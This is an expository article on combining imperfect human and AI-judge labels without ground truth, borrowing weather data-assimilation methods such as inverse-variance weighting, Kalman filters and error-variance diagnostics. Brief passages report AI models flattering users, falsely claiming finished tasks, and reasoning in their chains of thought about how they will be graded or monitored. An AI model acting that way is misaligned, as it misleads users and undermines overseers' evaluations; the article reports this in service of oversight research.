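# Combining imperfect human and AI judgments when no ground truth exists

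## Why human and AI labels must be combined without a known answer

In machine learning, a label is a judgment attached to an item, such as "accurate", "unsafe", a score out of ten, or a choice of the better of two answers. Developers use labels to train AI models and later to find out how well they behave. They can check some labels against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, for example by running a program's tests to see whether it works. For many other items, nobody has a correct answer to check the label against. People once supplied most of these labels, and AI models now supply many of them. A developer may therefore have two imperfect judgments of the same answer, one from a person and one from a model, and must decide how much to trust each.

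Weather forecasters have worked on a problem like this for decades. They combine a computer forecast with balloon and satellite readings, but never learn the exact state of the atmosphere. Their methods are called data assimilation, and the question here is how much of data assimilation applies to human and AI labels.

### How labels steer a model

The best-known way to shape a model's behaviour with labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences, typically by asking a person to pick the better of two answers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation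 algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model learns only from the labellers' choices, so if labellers tend to pick a confident tone over a correct figure, the training rewards confidence.

The labeller can also be an AI model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers fits them better. Training then goes on as before, with synthetic labels (labels produced wholly or partly by an AI model) in place of human ones. A language model that rates or compares outputs is called an AI judge. AI judges are attractive partly because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI one less than a cent, so the money for one human label buys at least a hundred synthetic ones.

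More recent methods give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist for grading answers that a computer can't verify. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains AI agents to research a question and write a report. A judge model checks the report against one criterion at a time, with supporting evidence for factual criteria, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 4. The score is divided by four and used to compute the reward. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model being trained grades its own answer, using a separate call for each rubric item, and the average of its yes-or-no verdicts becomes a reward. *SIGMA* hides the answer's chain of thought from the judge and keeps the calls separate so that one verdict cannot influence the next. These precautions are sensible, but they can do little to catch a false claim that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, because the judge has the same gap.

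### How far AI-made labels have spread

European rules have forced some disclosure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries lists synthetic data among the sources providers must describe. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three of its earlier models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as generators of synthetic data. It also states that specialised models may generate examples for purposes that include safety and evaluation, and that experienced professionals created data for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning and synthetic data partly from models that Anthropic has not put on the market. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports synthetic data, along with paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation,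 and adversarial testing".

Synthetic data includes whole documents and computer code as well as labels, and none of these filings gives the share of labels that came from a model. The companies keep such details private. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Anthropic scores zero for disclosing the sources of its synthetic data and zero for disclosing their purpose. Anthropic called both proprietary. The public record therefore shows that people and models both contribute to training, but not in what proportions.

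The companies disclose more about how they check finished models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering the user or claiming to have finished a task that was not done. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of an earlier system card amounted to Claude evaluating Claude. The evaluations also change from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores directly with those in older cards, because the graders, policies and datasets have changed.

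Companies still use human labels, and Lambert reports that they often treat their human data as a major technical advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Noise is error that scatters in all directions, so averaging many labels reduces it. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is error that leans one way. The rule is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and people have biases too. But if it is even roughly right, the two sources make different kinds of errors, and a developer who discards either one loses something the other cannot supply.

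### Three ways to lack a ground truth

The phrase "no ground truth" covers three different predicaments, and a method that works well in one can be useless in another.

Often a careful person could establish the right answer, but doing so for every item would cost too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, covers one such task, deciding whether single sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers used sentences instead of whole responses because trustworthy reference labels were easier to collect that way, and they collected 1,918 of them. These "golden" labels came from high-quality human raters, so they were also human judgments, only better ones. Where cost is the only obstacle, a developer can do the same on a small scale by paying for careful checks on a sample and measuring how often the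 cheap labels are wrong.

The problem is harder when a fact exists but the available raters cannot establish it. Whether a very large body of AI-written code contains a subtle flaw has a definite answer, but the people asked may have no dependable way to find it. Asking more people helps only if some can see what the others miss. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes how the term's meaning has changed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that might outperform people on most of the relevant skills, where the difficulty is insufficient human ability rather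 than scarce attention. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can suggest only a large number of inputs.

Scarcity may be the more pressing of the two for now. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before that output exceeds what experts can understand. They also find no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. System cards show that AI graders are in routine use, but a grader alone does not solve the problem that those protocols address.

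For questions of value or taste, there may be no hidden fact to estimate. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request made from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades whether the two answers have similar depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% without added instructions. It is not obvious what would make that score wrong, because two readers with different politics could disagree about what counts as equal treatment without either having misread anything. In such cases, the proper target may be the spread of human opinion. If 60 people in 100 prefer one answer and 40 the other, a method that treats the 40 as noisy readings of the majority view discards the split the developer wanted to measure. Some would go further and hold that human judgment is correct by definition on these questions,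 but that is a separate dispute.

### Agreement between raters

When the correct answer is unknown, a natural and easy check is whether the raters agree. Agreement measures how similar their labels are, which can be a poor indicator of how accurate they are.

Suppose three raters mark 100 statements as true or false, and 20 of the statements test a popular misconception. Ann and Ben both hold the misconception but mark the other 80 statements correctly, so they agree with each other on all 100 and are each right on 80. Carla doesn't hold the misconception but gets 10 of the other statements wrong. She is right on 90, yet she agrees with Ann and Ben on only 70. Ranking the raters by how often they agree with each other would therefore put Carla last, even though she is the most accurate.

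Real votes show a milder version of this problem. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 human ratings per sentence and took the majority verdict. It matched the golden label for 80.6% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual ratings, so voting helped but was still wrong for nearly one sentence in five. Some of the remaining error is random, and a larger panel would have removed it. Some may be error that the raters shared, but it is impossible to tell how much from the votes alone.

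A developer can run the same AI judge as often as desired and get a consensus that looks impressive but may be wrong. The DeepMind team sampled its AI rater 50 times per sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of confidence. That share tracked accuracy fairly well, but the team could establish this only because it had golden labels to compare with. Without them, agreement among the 50 samples could equally reflect a habit of the model. For example, Lambert notes that several studies have found that language models rate their own responses above those of other models.

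### The forecaster's version of the problem

A weather model is a set of equations for how air moves, warms and cools. It needs a starting state, and a bad one ruins the forecast. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published the first attempt at numerical forecasting, a six-hour forecast for two points in central Europe that took at least six weeks to compute by hand. It gave a surface pressure change of 145 millibars, far too large to be realistic, because his starting pressures and winds were out of balance.

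Weather forecasting centres build the starting state of each forecast by combining the background with observations. The background is the most recent forecast for the present hour. It has a value for every point on the model's grid, but it drifts away from the real atmosphere as its errors grow. The observations come from weather balloons, satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations. They measure the atmosphere itself, but they are unevenly spread, and every instrument has some error, which can make the model unstable if the readings are inserted directly. Forecasters therefore take the difference between each observation and the value the background predicted for it, called the innovation, and move the background part of the way towards the observation. How far they move it depends on the estimated errors of both. The result, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast,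 so later backgrounds retain information from old observations.

No one sees the true state of the atmosphere at any point in this cycle. Most of the air has no instrument in it, and the instruments that exist are imperfect. Even the error sizes used to set the weights are estimates. This makes the practice relevant to anyone with two sets of doubtful labels. Its parts correspond to those of the labeling problem as follows.

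| Weather forecasting | Oversight of AI |
|---|---|
| True state of the atmosphere | Correct answer, if there is one |
| Background (the model's forecast) | AI label |
| Observation | Human label |
| Innovation | Human label minus AI label |
| Analysis | Combined label |

The AI label serves as the background forecast because it is cheap enough to collect for every item, and because earlier human labels influenced the judge through its training, much as earlier observations influence a forecast. Human labels, like balloon readings, are few, expensive and new. For a single item, it makes no difference which source is called the background, because the arithmetic treats both the same way. The choice starts to matter once labels are used to train the next judge.

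This analogy still needs testing. No published work appears to apply the whole method of data assimilation to AI oversight, so the table rests on shared mathematics, not on a demonstration that the method works there. The analogy is also imperfect. Forecasts are based on physical laws, but no comparable theory underlies an AI judge's scores. Air does not react to a thermometer, whereas OpenAI has recorded models reasoning in their chains of thought about how it will grade or monitor them. On a question of taste, the top row of the table may be empty.

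### A running example

In the example used throughout, an AI model has written an answer, and two raters score its factual quality from 0 to 10. A human gives it 6 and an AI judge gives it 8. The error variance (the average squared random error) is 4 for the human's scores and 1 for the judge's. Taking square roots, the human's typical error is about two points and the judge's is about one. In the forecaster's terms, the background is 8, the observation is 6, and the innovation is 6 − 8 = −2.

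The example uses invented figures and simplified conditions. It assumes that the answer has a true score on this scale, that neither rater scores too high or too low on average, and that the human's errors are independent of the judge's. It also treats the variances of 4 and 1 as known, whereas a real developer would have to estimate them.

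## Weighting sources by the size of their errors

In the running example, the human gives a 6 and the judge gives an 8, but the human's error variance is four times the judge's. A simple average, 7, treats the two scores as equally good evidence and is less accurate than the judge's score alone. A little algebra gives a better compromise, and weather forecasters use the same algebra to correct their background forecasts.

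### The best average of two sources

Call the human's error variance h and the judge's j. Give the human's score a weight of w and the judge's a weight of 1 − w, so that the weights add up to one. Neither rater scores too high or too low on average, so the combined score doesn't either, whatever w is. The choice of w affects only how widely the combined score scatters around the true one. Its error is w times the human's error plus (1 − w) times the judge's. Squaring that sum and averaging over many answers gives

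variance of the combined score = w²h + (1 − w)²j

Squaring also produces a term containing the product of the two errors. This term averages out to zero because the errors are independent; if the raters tended to err in the same direction, it would remain and the best weights would change. The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, which means 2wh − 2(1 − w)j = 0. Solving for w gives

w = j / (h + j)

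The judge's variance is in the numerator of the human's weight because the combined score should rely more on the human when the judge is noisier. Equivalently, the rule weights each source in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. The precisions add, so the combined score has precision 1/h + 1/j and is always more precise than either source alone.

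With h = 4 and j = 1, the human's weight is 1/5 = 0.2 and the judge's is 0.8. The combined score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6, and its error variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8. Adding the human's score lowers the typical error slightly, from 1 point for the judge alone to about 0.9. The even split has an error variance of 1.25.

Giving the human any weight between 0 and 0.4 produces a lower error variance than using the judge alone, and weights near the best one do almost as well. For example, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 both give a variance of 0.85. A developer can therefore benefit from the human's ratings without knowing the exact error variances, but weighting both raters equally is worse than using the judge alone.

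The rule extends to any number of sources. Each additional human with an error variance of 4 adds a precision of 0.25, so four of them with independent errors match the judge's precision of 1. Whether or not the errors follow a bell curve, this weighting gives the smallest variance of any weighted average of unbiased, independent sources.

The variance of 0.8 does not depend on the scores. If the human had given 2 and the judge 10, the formula would still yield 0.8, although such a large gap should raise suspicion. The difference between the two scores has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so a typical gap is about 2.2 points and a gap of eight would be very rare. Forecasters use the sizes of gaps between scores to estimate the error variances.

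### The Kalman filter

Forecasters usually write the rule as a correction to the background. In the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, the correction takes the following steps, where P is the background's error variance and R is the observation's.

| Step | Rule | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | observation − background | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Gain | P / (P + R) | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 |
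| Analysis | background + gain × innovation | 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6 |
| Error variance of the analysis | (1 − gain) × P | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The gain is the same as the human's weight. The filter lets us repeat the calculation over time and apply it to many quantities at once.

Between one analysis and the next background, the error variance grows because the model is imperfect. Suppose a developer tracks the average quality of a system's answers from week to week, and the latest analysis is 7.6 with an error variance of 0.8. Quality may change during the week, which adds 0.2 to the variance. The next background then has a variance of 1, and a new human observation with a variance of 4 again gets a gain of 0.2. If the developer ignored the possible change, the variance would shrink with every observation. After twenty observations, the gain would be 0.04, so new human scores would hardly move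 the estimate.

When there are many quantities, P becomes a matrix. It holds the error variance of each quantity and, for each pair, a covariance that measures how much their errors tend to go in the same direction. The covariances allow a balloon reading over one town to also correct the background for the next town.

The same could work for labels. Suppose the judge scores two answers. The errors in the two scores each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, perhaps because one false belief affects both. A human scores only the first answer and gives it two points less than the judge did. The filter lowers the first score by 0.4, as before, and the second by (0.5 / 5) × 2 = 0.2. The human label would also correct the second score, which no human had checked. This follows from the equations, but a developer would have to find out which answers the judge tends to misjudge together.

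### Error sizes that change from case to case

A single error variance is a crude summary of a judge who may be reliable on school arithmetic but erratic on medieval law. Similarly, a weather forecast for a calm day deserves more trust than one for a developing storm, but the basic Kalman filter computes its gains from error variances set in advance.

Many forecasters therefore use an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) sets out the equations of the ensemble Kalman filter, which recomputes P from the spread of the forecasts at every step. The more the forecasts diverge, the larger P becomes and the more weight the observations get relative to the background.

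In the running example, suppose the judge's error variance is 0.25 on easy answers and 4 on hard ones, while the human's is always 4. On an easy answer, the human's weight is about 0.06 and the combined score is 7.9. On a hard answer, the weight is 0.5 and the combined score is 7. The raters gave the same two scores in both cases, so the combined score changes only because the judge's error variance does.

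*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies panels of AI judges whose error variances depend on both the judge and the item. The method first queries every judge several times on every item and measures how much the scores vary. It adds a safety margin to each variance estimate so that a judge whose few scores happened to agree doesn't look perfect. It then uses the rest of the budget where it reduces the error most and combines the new scores by inverse-variance weighting.

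The best way for the developer to spend that budget is to use, for each item, only the judge with the lowest product of price and error variance. Suppose one judge costs 1 cent per score with an error variance of 1, and another costs 10 cents with a variance of 0.25. For 10 cents, the developer can average ten scores from the cheaper judge, which gives a variance of 0.1, or buy one score from the other judge, with a variance of 0.25.

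That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that every judge is unbiased and that repeated scores have independent errors. Ten calls to the same model share its systematic errors. Lee and colleagues tested the method on stored scores from three models, which had rated items from the HelpSteer2 dataset for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The method did better than dividing queries evenly among the models, but its error levelled off above zero as the budget grew. They suggest this may be because the judges' average scores differ from the consensus scores used as the reference. Such a difference would be bias, which any method misses if it uses the scatter of a judge's own scores as its error variance.

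### What wrong variances do

All of these weights rely on estimated variances, so errors in those estimates matter. Tandeo and colleagues illustrate their effect with a toy experiment on a slowly varying series. Each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1, which represents model error. Each observation is the true value plus separate noise, also with a variance of 1. They reconstructed the series with a Kalman smoother, a version of the Kalman filter that also uses later observations, using assumed variances between 0.1 and 10.

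With the correct variances, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.71, compared with about 1 for the raw observations. The 95% intervals around the estimates contained the true value 95% of the time. Understating the variance of the model error gave the model too much weight in the reconstruction, and understating the variance of the observation error gave the noisy observations too much weight. Overstating one variance produced the same estimates as understating the other, because only the ratio of the two affects the weights.

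When they made both variances too small by the same factor, the ratio was still right and the error stayed at 0.71, but the 95% intervals contained only 36% of the true values. When both variances were too large, the error was again 0.71, and the intervals contained 100% of the true values because they were far too wide. The estimate therefore depends only on the ratio of the variances, but the width of the intervals also depends on their absolute size.

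The same happens in the running example if the developer assumes variances of 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 4 and 1. The combined score is still 7.6, but its stated variance falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and the 95% interval shrinks from about 7.6 ± 1.8 to 7.6 ± 0.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the narrower interval contains the true score less than half the time. This matters a great deal to someone who uses the stated confidence to decide which answers a human should check, though not to someone who needs only the score.

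False confidence can also spoil later estimates. Tandeo and colleagues explain that a small ensemble usually understates the background's error. The filter then gives new observations too little weight and also understates the error of the analysis, which makes the next background look even more certain. Eventually the forecasts can drift away from the observations. To prevent this, forecasters inflate the background variance, for example by multiplying it by a number greater than one.

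### Combining votes

Many labels are votes such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", and averaging them makes less sense than averaging scores. Suppose three raters err independently and have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on both accurate and inaccurate statements. The best rater votes "accurate" and the other two vote "inaccurate". The chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the statement is accurate, and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is inaccurate. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, "inaccurate" is slightly more likely to be correct.

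Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, and the comparison becomes a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. The three weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 (in natural logarithms), so the two weaker raters together have 2.23 and just outvote the best. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because the opposite of that rater's vote is the better guide. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

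Even the best possible rule can be barely more accurate than the best rater alone. In this example any two raters outvote the third, so the weighted vote always agrees with a simple majority. It is right with probability 0.902, compared with 0.9 for the best rater. In 1,000 statements, the two weaker raters together overrule the best about 110 times, correctly in about 56 cases and wrongly in about 54.

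If the best rater's accuracy were 0.91 instead of 0.9, that rater's weight would be 2.31 and the others could never outvote that rater, even together. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, when errors are independent, the weighted vote is more accurate than the best rater if the other raters' weights add up to more than the best rater's. An additional vote can therefore shift the odds without ever changing the verdict, whereas every additional independent, unbiased score lowers the variance of the combined score at least a little.

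With more than two options, agreement between raters counts for more. Ai and colleagues give a weight of log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)) for questions with K options. For K = 4, the three weights are 3.30, 2.48 and 1.95. The two weaker raters now easily outweigh the best one when they agree, because two independent raters who are both wrong would usually pick different wrong options. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options so that errors are spread evenly over the positions. Shuffling doesn't help if two models tend to pick the same wrong answer, which is likely when they have learned from similar data.

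The calculation also needs a starting point when the two answers aren't equally common. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) includes a term for this in a version of the rule for AI judges. The term is the log-odds of the answer before any votes, and it plays the same role as the background in data assimilation. If 5% of a system's responses are unsafe, the odds that a response is unsafe start at 1 to 19. A flag from a rater with 90% accuracy multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. Flags from all three raters raise the probability to 82%.

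In practice the accuracies are estimates too, and the log-odds weight changes sharply when an accuracy is near 0 or 1. A rater who answered all ten test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a rule that sets the weight to the estimated accuracy minus one half. This keeps a lucky rater from dominating, but it gives too little weight to an outstanding one. As the track records grow, the log-odds weights computed from them approach the ideal ones.

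Weights help more when the raters differ in quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulates six judges whose errors are independent. Weighting their votes gave only a small gain over equal votes when all the judges were strong and similar, but a meaningful one when their quality varied. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested real judges whose errors were correlated, and on three benchmarks the best single judge beat a vote weighted by accuracy.

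### Evaluating a system with experts who each know only part of the answer

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies inverse-variance weights to scalable oversight. It considers multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be able to say that it isn't a heart disease. This is a complementary label, which names a wrong option, whereas an ordinary label names the right one. The aim is to estimate an AI system's accuracy over a whole set of questions, so the method combines two estimates of that accuracy rather than two labels on one item.

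The procedure needs one specialist for each of the K options. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is that specialist's option. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary one. On average, there are K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one.

A system with accuracy A avoids the ruled-out option whenever it is right. When it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those at random, so it still avoids that option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, working backwards from q gives

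A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options (K = 4), a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time (q = 0.9) has an accuracy A of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This conversion multiplies the random error in q by K − 1. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, or about 3.9 in this case. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the developer needs 71.

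Yin and colleagues then merge the two estimates:

combined accuracy = w × (estimate from ordinary labels) + (1 − w) × (estimate from complementary labels)

The weight w on the ordinary estimate is the variance of the complementary estimate divided by the sum of both variances, as in the running example. Suppose a system answers 400 questions with four options each. It answers 72 of the 100 with ordinary labels correctly, and avoids the ruled-out option on 267 of the other 300. The ordinary labels give an estimated accuracy of 72%, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the complementary labels give 67%, with a standard error of about 5.4 points. The weight w is then 0.59, and the combined estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The developer can calculate both variances from the counts of right and wrong answers, without knowing how noisy the specialists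 are.

The formula assumes that the specialists' answers are correct. It also assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, which choosing the specialist at random ensures. If specialists could choose to reject the most plausible wrong option, the system would pick the rejected option more often and its estimated accuracy would be too low. Both sets of questions must come from the same population, and each question must have a correct option. Small violations can cause large errors when K is large. With 16 options, a bias of one percentage point in q shifts the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

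The experiments compared the estimates with the accuracy on all available ordinary labels. On four question sets, one of which the researchers ran with two kinds of prompt, the inverse-variance estimate was off by an average of 1.42 percentage points, compared with 1.60 for equal weighting and 1.92 for ordinary labels alone. But on GPQA, a small set of graduate-level science questions, it was off by 5.6 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary labels alone. The inverse-variance estimate more consistently had a smaller standard deviation, shown here in percentage points for three of the datasets.

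| Estimate | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Medical Abstracts | EDINET-Bench (financial reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels only | 2.38 | 0.96 | 7.13 |
| Both, equal weights | 1.80 | 0.74 | 8.98 |
| Both, inverse-variance weights | 1.79 | 0.73 | 6.53 |

On the first two datasets, nearly all of the benefit came from adding the complementary labels, and the choice of weights hardly mattered. EDINET-Bench has 16 options, and the system's accuracy on it was low. The complementary estimate there was so noisy that giving it equal weight was worse than leaving it out, as the even split was in the running example.

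Yin and colleagues simulated the experts in these experiments by generating complementary labels from the answer keys, so the experts never made a mistake and the main assumptions held automatically. The results confirm that the arithmetic works, but they don't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out a heart disease.

The same labels can also guide the design of an AI system. Yin and colleagues used two automated search programs, ADAS and AFlow, to find better ways to arrange a model's reasoning steps, guided by a score based on complementary labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers tried both the raw share q and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever did better. With ADAS on GPQA, using the raw share produced a system with 47.2% accuracy, compared with 42.4% using the corrected accuracy. On Medical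 Abstracts, the corrected accuracy did better, with 67.8% against 61.6% for the raw share. The researchers attribute this to the correction amplifying noise, which does the most harm on hard questions where the signal is weak.

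## Estimating error sizes from disagreement between sources

Inverse-variance weights require an estimate of each source's error variance. Without the true scores, a developer can only measure how far the sources differ from each other. Forecasters have worked out how much can be learned about the error variances from these differences and which assumptions are needed to estimate the rest.

### What two sources reveal

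Subtracting the judge's score from the human's removes the true score and leaves the difference between their errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of this difference is the sum of the two error variances, which is 5 in the running example. Forecasters call this difference the innovation and write its variance as P + R.

A developer who has both raters score thousands of answers can measure the total variance of 5 very accurately. But a human variance of 1 and a judge variance of 4 also add up to 5, as do two variances of 2.5. These splits would give the human a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 instead of 0.2. Statisticians call the split not identifiable, because every split predicts the same gaps between scores, and even unlimited data would not determine the right one without further assumptions.

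The total can still be used to check assumed variances. A developer who assumes variances of 0.4 and 0.1 expects the gaps to have a variance of 0.5, so a measured variance of 5 shows that the assumed variances are far too small. Forecasters can use the same check to decide how much to inflate an ensemble's variance. Tandeo and colleagues give a formula that subtracts the observation variance from the squared innovation and divides the result by the ensemble's variance. If the observation variance is 4, the ensemble's variance is 0.25 and the innovation variance is 5, the forecaster multiplies the ensemble's variance by (5 − 4) / 0.25 = 4. This works only because the forecaster takes the observation variance as given.

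One way to split the total is to compare the variances of the two sources' scores. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 3. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the human's scores have a variance of 3 + 4 = 7 and the judge's have 3 + 1 = 4. The developer can measure both variances. Subtracting one from the other cancels the variance of the true scores and leaves 7 - 4 = 3, the difference between the error variances. Since the error variances add up to 5 and differ by 3, they must be 4 and 1. Tandeo and colleagues describe a version of this method, called covariance matching, which compares past observations with a model simulation.

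The method fails if the raters use the scale differently. Suppose the judge's score rises by only half a point for each point of true quality, with the same random error as before. Its scores then have a variance of 1.75, and the gaps have a variance of 5.75. The method estimates an error variance of 5.5 for the human and 0.25 for the judge, so the judge looks four times as precise as before.

### Patterns across space

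Forecasters have another way to split the total because they have observations from many places. *Observation error specifications* (Desroziers, 2011) describes a method that Hollingsworth and Lönnberg published in 1986. It assumes that the errors at two weather stations are unrelated, while errors in the background tend to be similar at neighbouring places. So if the innovations at two stations tend to go in the same direction, errors in the background must be the cause.

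The forecaster calculates the covariance of the innovations for many pairs of stations, sorts the pairs by distance, and fits a curve. Suppose the covariance is 0.5 for stations 500 km apart and 0.8 for stations 200 km apart, and the curve approaches 1 as the distance shrinks to zero. The background's error variance is then 1. If the innovations at a single station have a variance of 5, the remaining 4 is the observations' error variance.

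Desroziers reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts applied this method and two others to AMSU-A, a satellite instrument that measures temperature. All three gave similar error sizes, much smaller than those the centre had been using, and showed no correlation between the errors of different channels. The centre then gave the instrument more weight, and its forecasts improved. This is good evidence that error estimates made without the truth can be useful, because forecasts can be checked against later observations.

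The mathematics suggests that a similar method might work for labels, with similarity between answers replacing distance between stations. The judge's errors would have to be correlated across similar answers and the humans' errors uncorrelated, which is more plausible if different people score the similar answers. But a misconception common among people would also make the humans' errors correlated, and the method would then wrongly attribute those errors to the judge.

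### The Desroziers diagnostics

Desroziers, Berre and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnosis of observation, background, and analysis error statistics in observation space*, proposed a popular check that costs almost nothing, because it uses only quantities that a forecasting centre already has after each analysis. For a single quantity, the equations are

average of (observation − analysis) × (observation − background) = R

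average of (analysis − background) × (observation − background) = P

In the running example, the analysis moves a fifth of the way from the judge's score to the human's, so the difference between observation and analysis is 0.8 times the innovation. The first average is therefore 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the second is 0.2 × 5 = 1, both of which are correct.

The equations hold if the analysis is a linear combination of the two sources, neither source is biased, their errors are independent, and the forecaster used the correct P and R to make the analysis. The forecaster doesn't know P and R in advance, so the usual practice is to guess them, calculate the averages, use those as the new P and R, and repeat.

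Desroziers explains the equations with a right-angled triangle. Its corners are the true value, the observation and the background, and the length of each side is the typical size of the difference between the values at its ends. The errors of the observation and background are independent, so their sides meet at a right angle at the true value. In the running example, these sides have lengths 2 and 1, and the hypotenuse is √5, or about 2.24. The best analysis is the point on the hypotenuse closest to the true value, and it divides the hypotenuse into segments of 1.79 and 0.45. Euclid showed that the square of each short side equals the hypotenuse times the segment next to that side, which gives 4 and 1 again.

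The picture also shows the weakness. A forecaster can measure only the hypotenuse, and the true value could lie anywhere on a semicircle drawn over it. A forecaster who puts the analysis in the wrong place will get the sides of a different triangle that fits the data equally well.

Ménard, Yang and Rochon (2009) proved in *Convergence and stability of estimated error variances derived from assimilation residuals* that repeating the calculation doesn't solve this. When the forecaster updates both variances, their sum becomes correct after one step, but their ratio never changes. A developer who starts by assuming variances of 2 and 2 gets 2.5 and 2.5, however many times they repeat the calculation. Both averages are fixed fractions of the innovation variance, so they add no information to it. A developer could easily mistake the stable result for evidence that the estimates are correct.

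Repeating the calculation does work if the forecaster already knows one of the variances. With the judge's variance held at its true value of 1 and a first guess of 1 for the human's, successive estimates of the human's variance are 2.5, 3.6 and 3.9, approaching 4. Holding the judge's variance at 0.5 by mistake makes the estimates approach 4.5 instead.

Differences in how each source's errors are correlated across space can also help separate them. Desroziers tested the diagnostics on a toy problem where the true observation error variance was 4 and the first guess was 1. When the background's errors were correlated over about 300 km and the observations' errors were uncorrelated, the estimate reached 3 after one step. When the observations' errors were correlated over 200 km, the first step hardly changed the guess and the estimate improved very slowly.

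Even a clear difference in scale isn't enough unless the forecaster uses it. In a similar test, Ménard and colleagues let the procedure estimate the variances and correlations together, and it wrongly found correlations in observation errors that had none. When they imposed the true correlations, the procedure found the true variances. Imposing incorrect correlations also produced a single stable answer, but it was wrong. With two scores on each answer and no known correlation pattern to impose, a developer can use the diagnostics only to check whether the total error variance is right.

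### Patterns over time

Forecasters can also compare innovations at successive times. If the gain is right, successive innovations are uncorrelated, because each analysis has already used all the information in the earlier observations. If the gain is too low, part of each background error remains and the next innovation tends to have the same sign. If it is too high, the analysis takes on too much of the observation's error and the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign.

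For a quantity that stays the same apart from random drift, this gives

average of (innovation × previous innovation) = P − gain × (P + R)

In the earlier example of a developer tracking a system's average quality from week to week, the right gain was 0.2. Suppose the developer uses 0.5 instead. The innovations then have a variance of 5.6, and the average product of successive innovations is −1.2. The developer can measure both numbers and use them to calculate P as −1.2 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 1.6 and R as 5.6 − 1.6 = 4. The background's variance, P, is higher than the 1 it would be with the right gain because the developer has been overcorrecting.

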